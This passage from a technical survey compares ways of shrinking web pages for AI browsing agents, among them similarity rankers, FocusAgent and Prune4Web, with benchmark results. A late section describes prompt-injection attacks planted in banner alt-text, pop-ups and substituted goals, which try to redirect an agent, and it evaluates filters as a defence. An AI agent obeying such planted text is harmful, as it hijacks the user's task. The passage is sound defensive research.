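On the account page, keeping only the best match and one neighbour on each side gives "Your account", the address and "Edit", which is close to ideal. Keeping the top three matches with one neighbour on each side restores all seven lines. A bounded window around the top three matches drops only the heading "Your account". Real pages are much larger, so the effect is less extreme, but scattered matches can still restore most of what the filter removed.

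### Scores from meaning

Word counts treat "edit" and "change" as unrelated. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the filter compares these lists with the same cosine formula as before. "Edit" would probably score above 0 for the task of changing an address, and a page with the word "shipping" would match a task with the word "delivery".

Two buttons that both say "Edit" would still get the same score, because they have the same embedding, unless the filter adds text from around them. An icon without a name would still have no text to embed. Near-matches such as "Track delivery" are still close to the task in meaning, so they tend to stay on the list, where they can mislead the acting model.

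A single embedding also has to represent everything in an element at once. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, keep a separate embedding for every token, each of which also reflects the words around it. ColBERT finds the best match in the document for each token of the query and adds up those matches:

$$S_{q,d} = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; E_{q_i} \cdot E_{d_j}$$

$E_{q_i}$ is the embedding of the query's *i*-th token and $E_{d_j}$ is that of the document's *j*-th token. The embeddings all have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. In "delivery address edit", the query's "delivery" and "address" have almost perfect matches, and "change" can match "edit". In "orders track delivery", only "delivery" has a close match. The sum isn't divided by the number of tokens in the document, so a long element has more chances to match than a short button.

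In ColBERT, as with ordinary embeddings, the model reads the query and the element separately. A trained classifier, or cross-encoder, reads them together as one text and outputs a number *z* for the pair, which becomes a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For training, Deng and colleagues use recorded steps in which a person chose an element. The chosen element gets the label *y* = 1, a random sample of the others gets *y* = 0, and training reduces the error

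$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)\,\right]$$

The classifier's score can reflect more than similarity to the task. If people in the training data often press "Edit" beside the thing they want to change, the classifier can learn that pattern, even when the task doesn't contain the word "Edit".

Reading the query and each element together takes more computation than embedding them separately. For a query of 100 tokens and a page of 580 elements with 20 tokens each, an embedding model processes the query once and each element once, or 11,700 tokens. A classifier processes the query again with every element, or 69,600 tokens. Lù and colleagues measured a similar ratio in running time on the same hardware. The Mind2Web classifier took 916 milliseconds per step and their own embedding model took 186, though their model was also smaller.

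Khattab and Zaharia report a much larger difference for ColBERT, which reordered search results over 170 times faster than rankers that read the query and document together. But their system had embedded all the documents before any query arrived. An agent often sees a page for the first time, so a filter has to embed its elements at that point, although it can reuse the embeddings of elements that haven't changed since the last step. A classifier can't reuse its scores because the query changes with every action.

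### The first trained rankers

Deng and colleagues first use fixed rules to drop invisible elements and those with little meaning. This cuts the average Mind2Web page from 1,135 elements to 580 and loses the needed element in about 5% of training cases. DeBERTa, a language model with only 86 million parameters, then ranks the rest. The needed element was among the model's top 50 in 88.9% of steps for new tasks on familiar websites, 85.3% for unfamiliar websites and 85.7% for unfamiliar subject areas.

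Those figures are good for a filter that keeps about 9% of the elements, but an average Mind2Web task has 7.3 steps. If misses were independent across steps, a filter with 88.9% recall per step would keep the needed element at every step in only about 42% of tasks.

The same ranker is poor at making the final choice. Its highest-scored element was correct only 22% to 27% of the time. Flan-T5 XL, the team's largest model, chose correctly in 42% to 55% of steps when given the ranker's top 50 elements.

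The larger model receives the 50 candidates in groups of five with the option "none of the above", and the winners go into new groups until one is left. Lù and colleagues count 13 model calls for 50 candidates, so this method loses some of the time that filtering should save. GPT-3.5 chose the right element only about 20% of the time, and Deng and colleagues suspect that one reason was its tendency to pick "none".

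Lù and colleagues needed a faster method for WebLINX and developed Dense Markup Ranking. It embeds the query and each element separately with a small model, MiniLM, which they trained to give the right element a cosine similarity of 1 with the query and the others 0. The method keeps the 10 highest-scoring elements, so the acting model can choose among them in a single call. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the needed element was among those 10.

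| Test set | MiniLM, read separately | DeBERTa, read together |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 74.3 | 76.9 |
| User can't see the screen | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Unfamiliar websites | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| Unfamiliar countries or regions | 51.0 | 52.8 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of task | 44.1 | 48.4 |

Reading the query and the elements separately lowered recall by only a few points and was five times as fast. Recall fell far more on new websites, where both rankers left the needed element off the list almost half the time. These figures are much worse than Mind2Web's, but the list is only a fifth as long and the average page has more elements. A follow-up paper, *From Context to Action* (2024), reworked the element texts and the history in the query, but recall still reached only about 50% to 55%.

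The description of the chosen elements can also affect the acting model's performance. Lù and colleagues trained two Flan-T5 models of the same size on WebLINX, both with the ten elements that Dense Markup Ranking selected. One received them in Mind2Web's format and scored 20.9 on the unfamiliar test sets. The other also received attributes, positions and the window size, and scored 23.8. The first model scored lower despite earlier training on Mind2Web, so the difference probably comes from the format.

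### Whether the ranker helped the acting model

Deng and colleagues say that filtering significantly improves the effectiveness and efficiency of large language models, but their main results don't show how the same model performs on the unfiltered page. Other researchers have made that comparison, and their findings conflict.

Huq, Bigham and Martelaro (2023), in *What's important here?*, gave Claude 2 a task and a Mind2Web page and asked for the most important elements. They supplied the page either as unfiltered HTML or as only the ranker's top 10 or top 50 elements. Filtering raised the accuracy of the chosen elements in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it lowered their other measure, how much of the right element the answers covered, in 8 of 12. The study used only 124 examples, divided among three test sets, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

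*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports results with and without the Mind2Web ranker because the ranker significantly degraded performance in the paper's experiments. In *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), Google's PaLM 2-L performed better with page summaries than with either the raw HTML or the trained ranker. All of these scores are from tests on recorded pages.

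Guo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested a ranker on live websites. They did the work in 2023 but posted it in 2026, so the models are old. WebArena has no recorded steps to learn from, so they trained the ranker, a DeBERTa model, on Mind2Web after rewriting that dataset's elements to look like lines of an accessibility tree. At each step, their agent kept the best-scoring half of the elements.

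| Success on WebArena, % | Full tree | Best half |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 1.97 | 2.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.65 | 5.84 |

LLaMA went from solving 16 of the 812 tasks to solving 24, while GPT-3.5 solved about seven fewer. Either change could be due to chance, because both models sampled their answers with some randomness. When the filter kept a fixed 50 elements instead of half, LLaMA solved 19 tasks (2.34%).

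The team has a plausible explanation for the opposite results. LLaMA could take in only about 4,000 tokens and GPT-3.5 about 16,000, so LLaMA had more to gain from a shorter page. If so, LLaMA's result shows that filtering helps a page fit in the context window, not that it helps by removing distracting elements. However, the paper also shows three tasks that LLaMA solved only with the filter, even though their full trees were at most about 5,000 characters long and should have fit in the window.

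The page usually fit in GPT-3.5's prompt, so filtering mostly hurt its performance by breaking up the layout and often removing the needed element. The ranker's recall was 0.63 on WebArena steps that the team had cleaned up by hand, whereas on Mind2Web the needed element was in the top 10 alone 81% of the time. ColBERT, which the team used without any training on web pages, did worse, with a recall of 0.52 on Mind2Web and 0.47 on WebArena.

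The filter's effect on GPT-3.5 varied by site. On GitLab, whose pages average around 100 elements and sometimes exceed 400, the model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 6.2%. On the shop, with about 50 elements per page, it fell from 13.4% to 7.5%. Page size alone does not explain the difference, because success also fell on the forum and the shop's administration site, which have about 100 elements per page, like GitLab.

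In one map task, GPT-3.5 without the filter typed "Schenley park" into the same box three times and the run ended. With the filter, which removed links such as "Make a Donation", it reached the right answer. In other tasks, the filter removed an essential element. Guo and colleagues consider this much worse than leaving in an irrelevant one, and suggest training rankers to avoid it even if more irrelevant elements remain.

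### A plain test on WorkArena

Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *FOCUSAGENT*, using a stronger model and untrained similarity scores. They ran GPT-4.1 on 330 WorkArena tasks, cut each page's accessibility tree into 200-token chunks, scored the chunks against the goal and past actions, and gave the agent the top ten. One version scored the chunks with BM25 and another with OpenAI embeddings.

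| What GPT-4.1 receives | Success rate, % | Share kept, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 53.0 | 100 |
| Top ten chunks by BM25 | 40.6 | 46 |
| Top ten chunks by embedding | 40.3 | 44 |
| First 5,000 tokens or so | 41.8 | 54 |

Both filters lost over 12 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. Embeddings did no better than word matching. More surprisingly, neither did better than cutting off the end of the page, which ignores the task, although the cut page was somewhat longer than the filtered ones.

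Part of the loss may come from the chunks rather than the scores. A chunk can begin or end in the middle of an element, and one in the paper's examples starts with the leftover text "=False". The agent also seems to have received the chunks in order of score, since the top of one example page appears only in the seventh chunk. Shuffling a page's elements is known to hurt agents badly, so a filter that kept whole elements in their original order might lose less with the same scores.

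Kerboua and colleagues chose 200 tokens after also trying 50, 100 and 500, so the chunk size at least wasn't arbitrary. They explain their results by saying that the embedding model was too general and wasn't trained for the task, and that some chunks are needed to understand a page even though the goal doesn't mention them.

### Why similar text is not always relevant

Labels such as "Edit", "Save", "Next" and "OK" mean something only in combination with the things around them, so they rarely resemble a task. The next step on the account page is harder still. Suppose that the agent has pressed "Edit", typed a new street and pressed "Save" without giving a postcode. Part of the page now reads:

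```
51  textbox  "Street"   "8 Oak Lane"
52  textbox  "Postcode"
53  text     "Required"
54  button   "Save"                    clickable
60  link     "Delivery information"    clickable
61  link     "Change cookie settings"  clickable
```

The two footer links share words with "change delivery address", but the four lines that matter do not. Embeddings would help with "Street" and "Postcode", which are close in meaning to "address", but much less with "Required". That word is the result of the agent's last action, and without it the agent may fail to identify why the form is still open. The contents of the street box also matter because they show that the agent has already filled it in.

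An agent may also need to know which box is ticked, which tab is open or how a table is sorted. These details describe the state of the page, while the task usually describes the result the user wants.

Including past actions in the query helps only partly, because similarity alone doesn't distinguish actions the agent should repeat from those it has finished. If the query says that the agent typed into "Street" and pressed "Save", word matching will raise the scores of both elements. The agent needs "Save" again, but it has finished with "Street", and the score of the empty "Postcode" box doesn't rise.

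A trained classifier can learn some of this, such as that people usually press "Save" after filling in a form. But in Mind2Web the right answer is the element a person clicked, typed into or selected from, not text the person only read, so training gives the classifier no reason to rank "Required" or the address text highly. Restoring neighbours makes up for this when the text is nearby, as it is here, but an error message at the top of a long form would be lost.

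### Combining several scores

If every score misses some needed elements, a filter can keep whatever any of them selects. *RecAgent*, a phone agent that Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*, presented in August 2025, works this way. Before filtering, a language model turns the task into a subgoal for the current screen, such as "click the search bar". Three methods then pick elements for that subgoal:

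- matching keywords, either exactly or approximately
- comparing embeddings
- asking a language model which elements serve the purpose

The acting model receives the union of the three selections. This raises recall, because an element is dropped only if all three methods miss it, but it also keeps every near-match that any of them selects.

Using a subgoal as the query makes it easier to match the right element. On the half-finished form, "enter the postcode" matches the right box, while "change delivery address" does not. However, the language model must process the unfiltered screen to write such a subgoal, so most of the reasoning happens before any elements are scored.

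In one of the paper's examples, the subgoal is to open a shopping app, and the filter reduces 47 elements to 5. The 5 include Pinduoduo and Jingdong, two Chinese shopping apps that keyword matching alone couldn't have found from their names.

*RecAgent* also retries after a failed choice. A language model compares the screens before and after each action and decides whether the action brought the agent closer to the subgoal. If not, the agent goes back to the earlier screen, removes the element it tried from the list and chooses again. This is practical because a short list leaves few alternatives to try. But some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone, and retrying doesn't help if the filter has removed the right element.

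Hao and colleagues tested the two parts on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Filter | Retry | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40.5 |
| No | Yes | 42.1 |
| Yes | No | 43.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 47.8 |

The filter alone added 3 points, or three to four tasks, which is too few to prove much. The two parts together added 7.3 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. That fits the idea that retrying works better with a short list, though the numbers are small here too. The first row matches the score of M3A, the older agent that *RecAgent* builds on, so some of the gain in the other rows may come from the added planning step.

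To test the filter more directly, the team built ComplexAction, a set of 62 screens from popular Chinese apps. Most of the screens have hundreds of elements, and the agent has to perform one stated action on each screen, such as refreshing the page or sorting a list.

| Elements selected by | Correct actions, % | Screens out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.5 | 40 |
| Keywords only | 53.2 | 33 |
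| Embeddings only | 56.4 | 35 |
| Language model only | 66.1 | 41 |
| All three | 69.3 | 43 |

This test has no chunks, and the query already describes the action the agent should take, so it suits similarity scoring about as well as a test can. Keywords and embeddings, each used alone, still did worse than no filter, as they did on WorkArena. Hao and colleagues attribute this to poor recall of the needed elements. The language model's selection alone solved one more screen than the unfiltered agent. The union of all three methods' selections did best, but it solved only three more than the unfiltered agent.

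## Selecting elements with a language model

A person who wants to change an address looks for something like an "Edit" button beside it, even though the two labels share no words. A language model can make the same connection, and in *RecAgent*'s test it did better than keywords or embeddings alone.

FocusAgent uses a language model as its only filter. Kerboua and colleagues presented it in October 2025, in the same paper as their WorkArena test of BM25 and embeddings. A 2026 revision adds more models and gives slightly different figures.

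### How FocusAgent picks lines

A second model, usually smaller than the acting model, does the selecting. At every step of a task:

1. A program numbers the lines of the accessibility tree.
2. The selecting model receives the numbered tree and the user's goal, with instructions to return whatever the agent needs to understand the page and act on it.
3. It reasons in writing, then answers with ranges of line numbers.
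4. The program deletes all other lines and leaves placeholders that give the number of lines removed.
5. The acting model reads the shortened tree and chooses an action.

On the account page, the selecting model might answer with lines 1 to 3, and the acting model would then read this:

```
10  heading  "Your account"
14  text     "Delivery address 12 Mill Road"
17  button   "Edit"             clickable
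... pruned 4 lines ...
```

The selecting model doesn't rewrite the page, so it can't garble a label or add a button that doesn't exist. The remaining lines are whole and in their original order, unlike the chunks in the similarity test.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to go to the hardware store on ServiceNow and order six Apple Watches. The selecting model kept the link to the hardware section and also the shopping cart, on the grounds that the agent would need the cart after choosing the item. It dropped the search box because the task required going to the store first. A filter based on similarity scores could have matched the word "hardware" but probably would not have kept the cart.

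The share of tokens the filter keeps depends on the task. It kept only about 20% in most sorting tasks, because sorting a table doesn't require reading its rows. It kept about 80% in tasks that involve setting up a list filter.

### What the success rates support

The table gives the revised results with GPT-4.1 as the acting model on 330 WorkArena tasks and 381 WebArena tasks. The figures after ± are standard errors.

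| What GPT-4.1 reads | WorkArena success, % | Share kept, % | WebArena success, % | Share kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 53.6 ± 2.7 | 100 | 36.5 ± 2.5 | 98 |
| Lines chosen by GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5 ± 2.7 | 49 | 32.3 ± 2.4 | 41 |
| Lines chosen by GPT-5-mini | 53.2 ± 2.7 | 39 | 39.6 ± 2.5 | 47 |
| First 5,000 tokens or so | 44.5 ± 2.7 | 56 | 29.1 ± 2.3 | 62 |

The figures in the 2025 version lead to the same conclusions.

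If two runs are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 3.8 points on WorkArena and 3.5 on WebArena. A difference needs to be about twice that size before chance is an unlikely explanation. Cutting off the tree causes losses above that threshold on both benchmarks, 9.1 points on WorkArena and 7.4 on WebArena. The losses with GPT-4.1-mini as the selecting model, 2.1 and 4.2 points, are below it. The filter may still reduce performance, since the WorkArena result is compatible with anything from a loss of almost 10 points to a gain of about 5.

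With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the acting model and GPT-4.1-mini selecting elements, the success rate fell from 56.7% to 52.7% on WorkArena and from 44.6% to 39.9% on WebArena. Neither drop is conclusive by itself, but success fell in all four comparisons with this selecting model. The average drop was just under 4 points, about twice its standard error.

The paper's analysis of failures allows a more sensitive comparison on WorkArena because it counts the tasks that an agent solved with the full tree but not with the filter, 15 for GPT-4.1 and 18 for Claude. If these counts come from the same runs as the success rates, GPT-4.1 must also have solved about 8 tasks only with the filter, and Claude about 5. A split of 15 to 8 could easily be chance, but one as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about once in a hundred times if the filter made no difference. That estimate assumes the tasks are independent,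 which isn't fully true because WorkArena has ten versions of each kind. Still, the filter probably made Claude fail some tasks it would otherwise have solved.

The filter helped a weaker acting model on WorkArena. The score of Qwen3-235B, an open model, rose from 27.0% with the full tree to 33.9% when GPT-4.1-mini selected the lines and 38.2% when GPT-5-mini did. The larger gain is three times its standard error. On WebArena, its score stayed at 22%.

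Similarity filters also do better in the revised paper than in the first version. With chunks of 400 tokens instead of 200, BM25 reached 53.3% on WorkArena while keeping 68% of the tree, so matching the full tree's score there doesn't require a language model to select elements.

### When the selecting model pays for itself

The selecting model reads the whole tree, so its own input has to be cheap. Suppose that it costs $C_s$ per token, the acting model costs $C_a$, and the share kept is $\alpha$. The filter saves money if

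$$C_s + \alpha\, C_a < C_a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha < 1 - \frac{C_s}{C_a}$$

Kerboua and colleagues assume $0.40 per million tokens for the selecting model and $2 for the acting model, so the filter has to remove at least 20% of the tree to break even. Input tokens for all 330 WorkArena tasks cost $55.60 with the full tree, $45.10 with GPT-4.1-mini selecting and $38.10 with GPT-5-mini. BM25 with the larger chunks cost $34.30. These figures exclude output tokens, which matter here because the selecting model writes out its reasoning at every step. The extra call also added an average of 7.6 seconds to a step that otherwise took 2.5.

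### What the filter removed by mistake

In most of the failed tasks, the agent ran out of steps, often while repeating the same clicks and scrolls. One task was to order an iPad mini in a particular colour and storage size. The selecting model kept the product listing but dropped a "Preview" button that opens the panel with those options. The agent scrolled to look for the options, and 11 of its 15 actions were repeats. Agents with the full tree recovered from such situations in three to nine steps.

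Claude's most striking failures with filtered pages were on four tasks that asked for the highest or lowest value in a chart. Given the full page, Claude read the answer from it and finished in one step. The values were in the alternative text of images, which the selecting model tended to drop in favour of navigation links. Without the values, Claude searched other pages and used up all 15 steps.

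The importance of the "Preview" button and the image text is clear only when one knows what the button leads to and what the text contains. A language model can be better than a similarity score for working this out, but only if it evaluates each line against the task, which a small model given hundreds of lines sometimes doesn't do.

### Instructions, history and an outline of what is gone

FocusAgent normally tells the selecting model to keep a line if it is unsure. Kerboua and colleagues compared this with other instructions on 114 tasks from WebArena's forum, with GPT-4.1 acting and GPT-4.1-mini selecting:

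| Instructions to the selecting model | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| Soft: keep a line if unsure | 52.6 |
| Soft, with the agent's history added | 45.6 |
| Neutral: no advice about unsure cases | 39.5 |
| Aggressive: remove a line if unsure | 47.8 |

Each figure has a standard error of 4.7 points. The 13-point gap between soft and neutral instructions is about two standard errors of the difference, while chance could explain the gaps between soft instructions and the others. Neutral instructions oddly did worse than aggressive ones, which removed more of the page, but this may be partly luck. On WorkArena the instructions made little difference. Telling the model to keep lines it is unsure about still makes sense, since a missing element usually does more harm than an extra one.

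The history includes the agent's earlier actions and its written reasoning. Kerboua and colleagues suggest that this reasoning, written by GPT-4.1, confuses the smaller model. The history may also be less useful for a selecting model than for a similarity score, because the model can see from the page how far the task has got. On the half-finished address form, it can infer most of what it needs from the filled-in street, the empty postcode and the word "Required". The evidence that the history does harm is weak, since the drop was 7.0 points on the forum, about one standard error, and 1.5 points on WorkArena.

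The other design choice is what to leave in place of the deleted lines. Instead of a single placeholder, the filter can keep an outline with each line's identifier and role:

```
10  heading  "Your account"
14  text     "Delivery address 12 Mill Road"
17  button   "Edit"             clickable
21  heading  ... removed ...
23  link     ... removed ...
30  heading  ... removed ...
32  link     ... removed ...
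```

The acting model can then tell that the page has two more links, but not where they lead.

In an earlier paper, *LineRetriever* (July 2025), the same team, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, also tested a filter that works almost exactly like FocusAgent. Its stated aim was to keep what the agent will need for its next moves as well as what matches the goal. They argued that a page contains the effects of earlier actions, which a planner needs and a similarity score ignores. The table compares the two ways of removing lines, with GPT-4.1 acting and GPT-4.1-mini selecting. It gives success rates in percent, with the share kept in brackets.

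| Filter and benchmark | Full tree | Removed lines deleted | Outline kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocusAgent, WorkArena | 53.6 | 51.5 (49) | 53.9 (78) |
| LineRetriever, WorkArena | 52.7 | 44.8 (39) | 49.1 (70) |
| LineRetriever, WebArena | 32.3 | 24.9 (27) | 30.2 (76) |
| LineRetriever, WebLINX | 13.9 | 14.1 (28) | 13.7 (82) |

On the live benchmarks, the outline improved scores by 2 to 5 points in all three comparisons. No single gain is conclusive, but together they are about large enough to take seriously. Kerboua and colleagues suggest that a heavily pruned tree no longer resembles the trees the acting model learned to read. An outline also shows the model that something is missing more clearly than a placeholder for 181 lines does. On WebLINX's recorded pages, the outline made no difference.

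Keeping the outline leaves 78% of the tree. That removes most of the savings and puts FocusAgent close to its break-even point, so FocusAgent deletes the lines completely.

Without the outline, LineRetriever lost 7.4 points on WebArena, more than twice the standard error of that loss, so that version clearly removed too much. It is unclear whether LineRetriever's emphasis on future steps helped, because the main results don't include the same filter without it. WebArena scores are also noisy. With the full tree, GPT-4.1 solved 32.3% of the 381 tasks in the LineRetriever paper and 36.5% in the FocusAgent paper, a gap of 4.2 points, which is as large as the loss that FocusAgent's filter seemed to cause on the benchmark.

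### Keywords from a model and scores from a program

A model can also direct the filtering without reading the page's code. *Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a planner, a filter and a grounder. The planner receives the task, the history and a screenshot, and writes a sub-task such as "find the destination field". The filter model reads only this sub-task and writes a list of weighted keywords. A fixed program then uses the keywords to score every element in the DOM, and the grounder chooses the element to act on from the 20 with the highest scores.

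Before scoring, the program keeps only interactive elements and attaches other text to the nearest one. The score of an element $e$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(e) = \sum_{a \in e} \sum_{k} w_k \, \alpha_{k,a} \, \beta_a$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of keyword $k$, and $a$ runs over the element's text and attributes. The factor $\beta_a$ is highest for visible text, lower for descriptive attributes such as accessibility labels, and lowest for class names and the like. The factor $\alpha_{k,a}$ depends on how well the keyword matches, from an exact match down through a phrase and a single word to an approximate spelling.

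Zhang and colleagues specify the order of these factors but not their values. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, setting $\beta$ to 1 for visible text, and $\alpha$ to 1 for an exact match and 0.6 for a single word. Suppose the planner writes "click Edit beside the delivery address" and the filter model gives "edit" a weight of 40 and "delivery" and "address" 10 each. If only labels count, these values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the "Edit" button a score of 40, "Track delivery" 10 × 0.6 = 6, and "Change language" 0.

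This method also matches words, and it works because the planner has already found the button in the screenshot. If the planner only repeated the user's words, the label "Edit" would score 0, as it did with BM25, and the button's score would depend on whether the program had attached the address text to it. The method therefore relies more on the sub-task than on the scoring.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filtering separately, with the goal of finding the right element. They supplied correct sub-tasks, which GPT-4o had written from recorded Mind2Web steps.

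| Grounder | Candidates | Recall in the top 20, % | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | Full HTML | – | 46.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | Keyword filter | 97.46 | 88.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | 20, always including the right one | – | 90.28 |
| GPT-4o | Keyword filter | 85.56 | 80.65 |
| GPT-4o | 20, always including the right one | – | 82.83 |

Filtering nearly doubled the small model's accuracy, bringing it within 2 points of the accuracy with a filter that never loses the right element. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did just as well once trained, so writing keywords for a good sub-task must be fairly easy. But the table has no result for GPT-4o with the full HTML, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model benefits from filtering.

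When the planner had to write its own sub-tasks, the best version of the system chose the right element in 49% to 58% of steps on Mind2Web's three test sets. This is far more realistic than the 88% result, and most of the difference presumably comes from planning. The system got 52.4% of steps fully correct on new tasks, almost the same as the original Mind2Web system's 52.0%. It did better than the original on unfamiliar websites (44.9% against 38.9%) and unfamiliar subject areas (46.1% against 39.6%).

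Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test on live websites, comparing the keyword filter with a model that picks the top elements directly. GPT-4o completed 42.1% of tasks with either method, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.3% to 31.6%. The paper describes 30 tasks, but these percentages are consistent with 19. If so, GPT-4o-mini's gain is a single task.

Enomoto and colleagues independently tested both approaches on 33 WorkArena tasks, using the open model Qwen3.5-122B as the agent. The agent solved 48.5% of the tasks with the full HTML, about 32% when an HTML version of FocusAgent picked 50 elements, and about 24% when Prune4Web picked 10. These figures are rough because there were few tasks, and the conditions were harsher than in the original papers. FocusAgent had to return a fixed number of elements, so it couldn't keep extra ones in uncertain cases, and Prune4Web returned half its usual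 number. The results suggest that FocusAgent's small losses depend on it being able to keep much of the page.

### Filtering out planted instructions

A filter that keeps only what the task needs should also drop prompt injections, so the agent could continue the task. The usual alternative is a guard model that stops the run when it detects an attack, which still lets an attacker prevent the task from being completed.

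Kerboua and colleagues tested this on the 114 forum tasks. In the banner attack, an image carries instructions in its alternative text telling the agent to visit another address. The pop-up attack puts similar text in a window over the page, where it appears in the accessibility tree but not on the screen. A third attack uses a banner to replace the user's goal with a similar one, drawn from the same family of WebArena tasks. The defended agent combines the filter with a warning about possible attacks, and the team also tested the warning alone. With GPT-4.1 acting, the percentages were as follows, with attack success before the slash and task success after it:

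| Attack | No defence | Warning only | Filter and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51.8 | – / 50.9 | – / 51.8 |
| Banner | 32.4 / 34.8 | 32.1 / 39.2 | 0.9 / 42.1 |
| Pop-up | 90.4 / 0 | 73.4 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
| Similar goal | 66.4 / 5.3 | 44.7 / 33.6 | 0.9 / 47.4 |

The fall in attack success is far too large to be chance, and the warning alone explains little of it for the banner and pop-up attacks. The filter did not lower task success when there was no attack, whereas false alarms from a guard model lowered it from 51.8% to 46.5%. The gain in task success under the banner attack, from 34.8% to 42.1%, is only about one standard error.

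The similar-goal result is the most impressive, because a filter based on similarity would probably have ranked the planted text near the top. The selecting model evidently distinguished the text from the page's ordinary content. It failed mainly on pages with little ordinary content, such as an error page or a page with a single image, where it returned the planted text.

The filter stopped the pop-up attack, but the agent completed only 2.0% of the tasks because the pop-up stayed on the real screen and blocked everything behind it. This problem is harder to fix than the one with the free-delivery offer on the account page, because the planted text was in the close button itself. Showing the agent the button would also have shown it the attack. Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the text from such an element but keeping the element.

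A model that follows warnings may not need the filter. With the warning alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read the close button and never followed a banner or pop-up. It completed 20.2% of the pop-up tasks, compared with 1.8% when the filter was added.

### Why selecting may be easier than acting

When one language model selects elements to protect another from a long, distracting page, the selecting model still has to read that page. It is often the weaker of the two, so it should be more easily distracted, and any planted text reaches it first.

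Selecting elements is more forgiving than acting on them, though. The acting model must choose one element, while the selecting model can return both "Edit" and "Track delivery" and leave the choice to the acting model. If a distractor causes the selecting model to keep an extra line, the acting model is no worse off than with the full page, so selection does harm only when it drops a needed line. The Mind2Web ranker, for instance, was much better at keeping the right element in its top 50 than at ranking it first, and the small models that Du and colleagues tested could often repeat evidence that they then failed to use.

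FocusAgent gives more direct evidence that a model can be a poor agent on these pages and still choose well what to keep. Qwen3-235B solved only 27.0% of WorkArena tasks when it acted on the full tree. When it selected lines for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 solved 51.5%, close to the 53.6% it solved with the full tree. But GPT-4.1 solved only 43.9% when the much smaller Qwen3-8B selected the lines.

The division of work also limits what an attacker can achieve. The selecting model outputs only line numbers, so planted text can't make it visit an address or send a message. The text can hijack the agent only if the selecting model keeps it and the acting model then follows it. But the attacks in these tests gave orders to the agent, and none was written to make the selecting model treat certain lines as essential. An attacker who knew about the filter could try that, or try to get a line deleted, such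 as a notice of an extra charge. The very low attack rates therefore don't show how well the filter would work against someone trying to defeat it.

Other designs avoid having one model read the full text at once. In *WebChallenger* (2026), a model first chooses sections of the page from short summaries, then picks elements within them. Prune4Web's planner receives only the screenshot, so it misses text hidden in an image's description. In both designs, if a summary leaves out the "Edit" button or the planner overlooks it, later stages are unlikely to recover it.

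A model that understands a page well enough to select its relevant elements may be able to do the whole task itself, so it is also worth trying as the agent. GPT-4.1-mini, acting alone on the full tree, solved 47.9% of the WorkArena tasks and 31.3% of the WebArena tasks. When it selected lines for GPT-4.1, the pair solved 51.5% and 32.3%, and neither difference exceeds its standard error. The small model would have been far cheaper alone, because reading the full trees accounted for only $11.30 of the pair's $45.10 on WorkArena.

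## Filtering screenshots, stored notes and past observations

Most of the filters described so far shorten a text version of the current page. An agent's prompt can also contain a screenshot, notes about how an app works, and observations from earlier steps. These also add tokens and distractors, but each poses a different problem for a filter. A screenshot has no lines to delete, a stored note can be wrong, and an old observation describes a screen that may have changed.

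### Half a screenshot

In July 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether the parts of the screen away from the correct click distract a model that works from screenshots. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on AITW's phone tasks and gave it the current screenshot along with its last four actions. The model got 66.0% of steps right. When they kept only the half of each screenshot that contained the correct click, it got 68.8%.

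Choosing which half of the screenshot to keep requires knowing where the agent should click, so a working agent couldn't make this crop. The crop also halves the area where the click can be, and some of the 2.8 points may come from that hint rather than from removing distractors.

The team then built an agent, SimpAgent, and covered part of the screenshot in half of its training examples. A program painted over a random rectangle, in some versions as much as half of the screen. The area to click is small, so the rectangle usually covers something else. In use, the agent always receives the whole screenshot, so the method saves no tokens. It trains the model to be robust, much like training on word problems with distractors.

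With four past screenshots also in the prompt, masking raised step success from 69.0% to 71.5% on AITW and from 74.9% to 77.4% on GUI-Odyssey, a set of longer phone tasks. It added only 0.9 points on AndroidControl. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to less interference from unrelated elements, but one of their results fits this explanation poorly. When they placed the rectangles mostly away from the correct click, which should hide more unrelated elements and fewer useful ones, the gain was only about 1 point, less than with random placement. Masking may help mainly because it makes the training examples more varied.

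### Dropping image patches by relevance

A model reads a screenshot as a grid of small square patches, each of which becomes a token. A filter can score these patches against the task and drop the lowest-scoring ones, just as a text filter drops elements. In *FocusUI*, Ouyang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for grounding, with instructions that each describe one element. Screenshots made up at least 84% of the tokens in the grounding prompts they examined.

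A small scoring module compares each patch with the words of the instruction. If $\tilde v_i$ is the embedding of patch $i$, $\tilde e_j$ is that of the instruction's $j$-th token, and all embeddings have length 1, the score is the average cosine similarity over the $N$ tokens:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde v_i \cdot \tilde e_j$$

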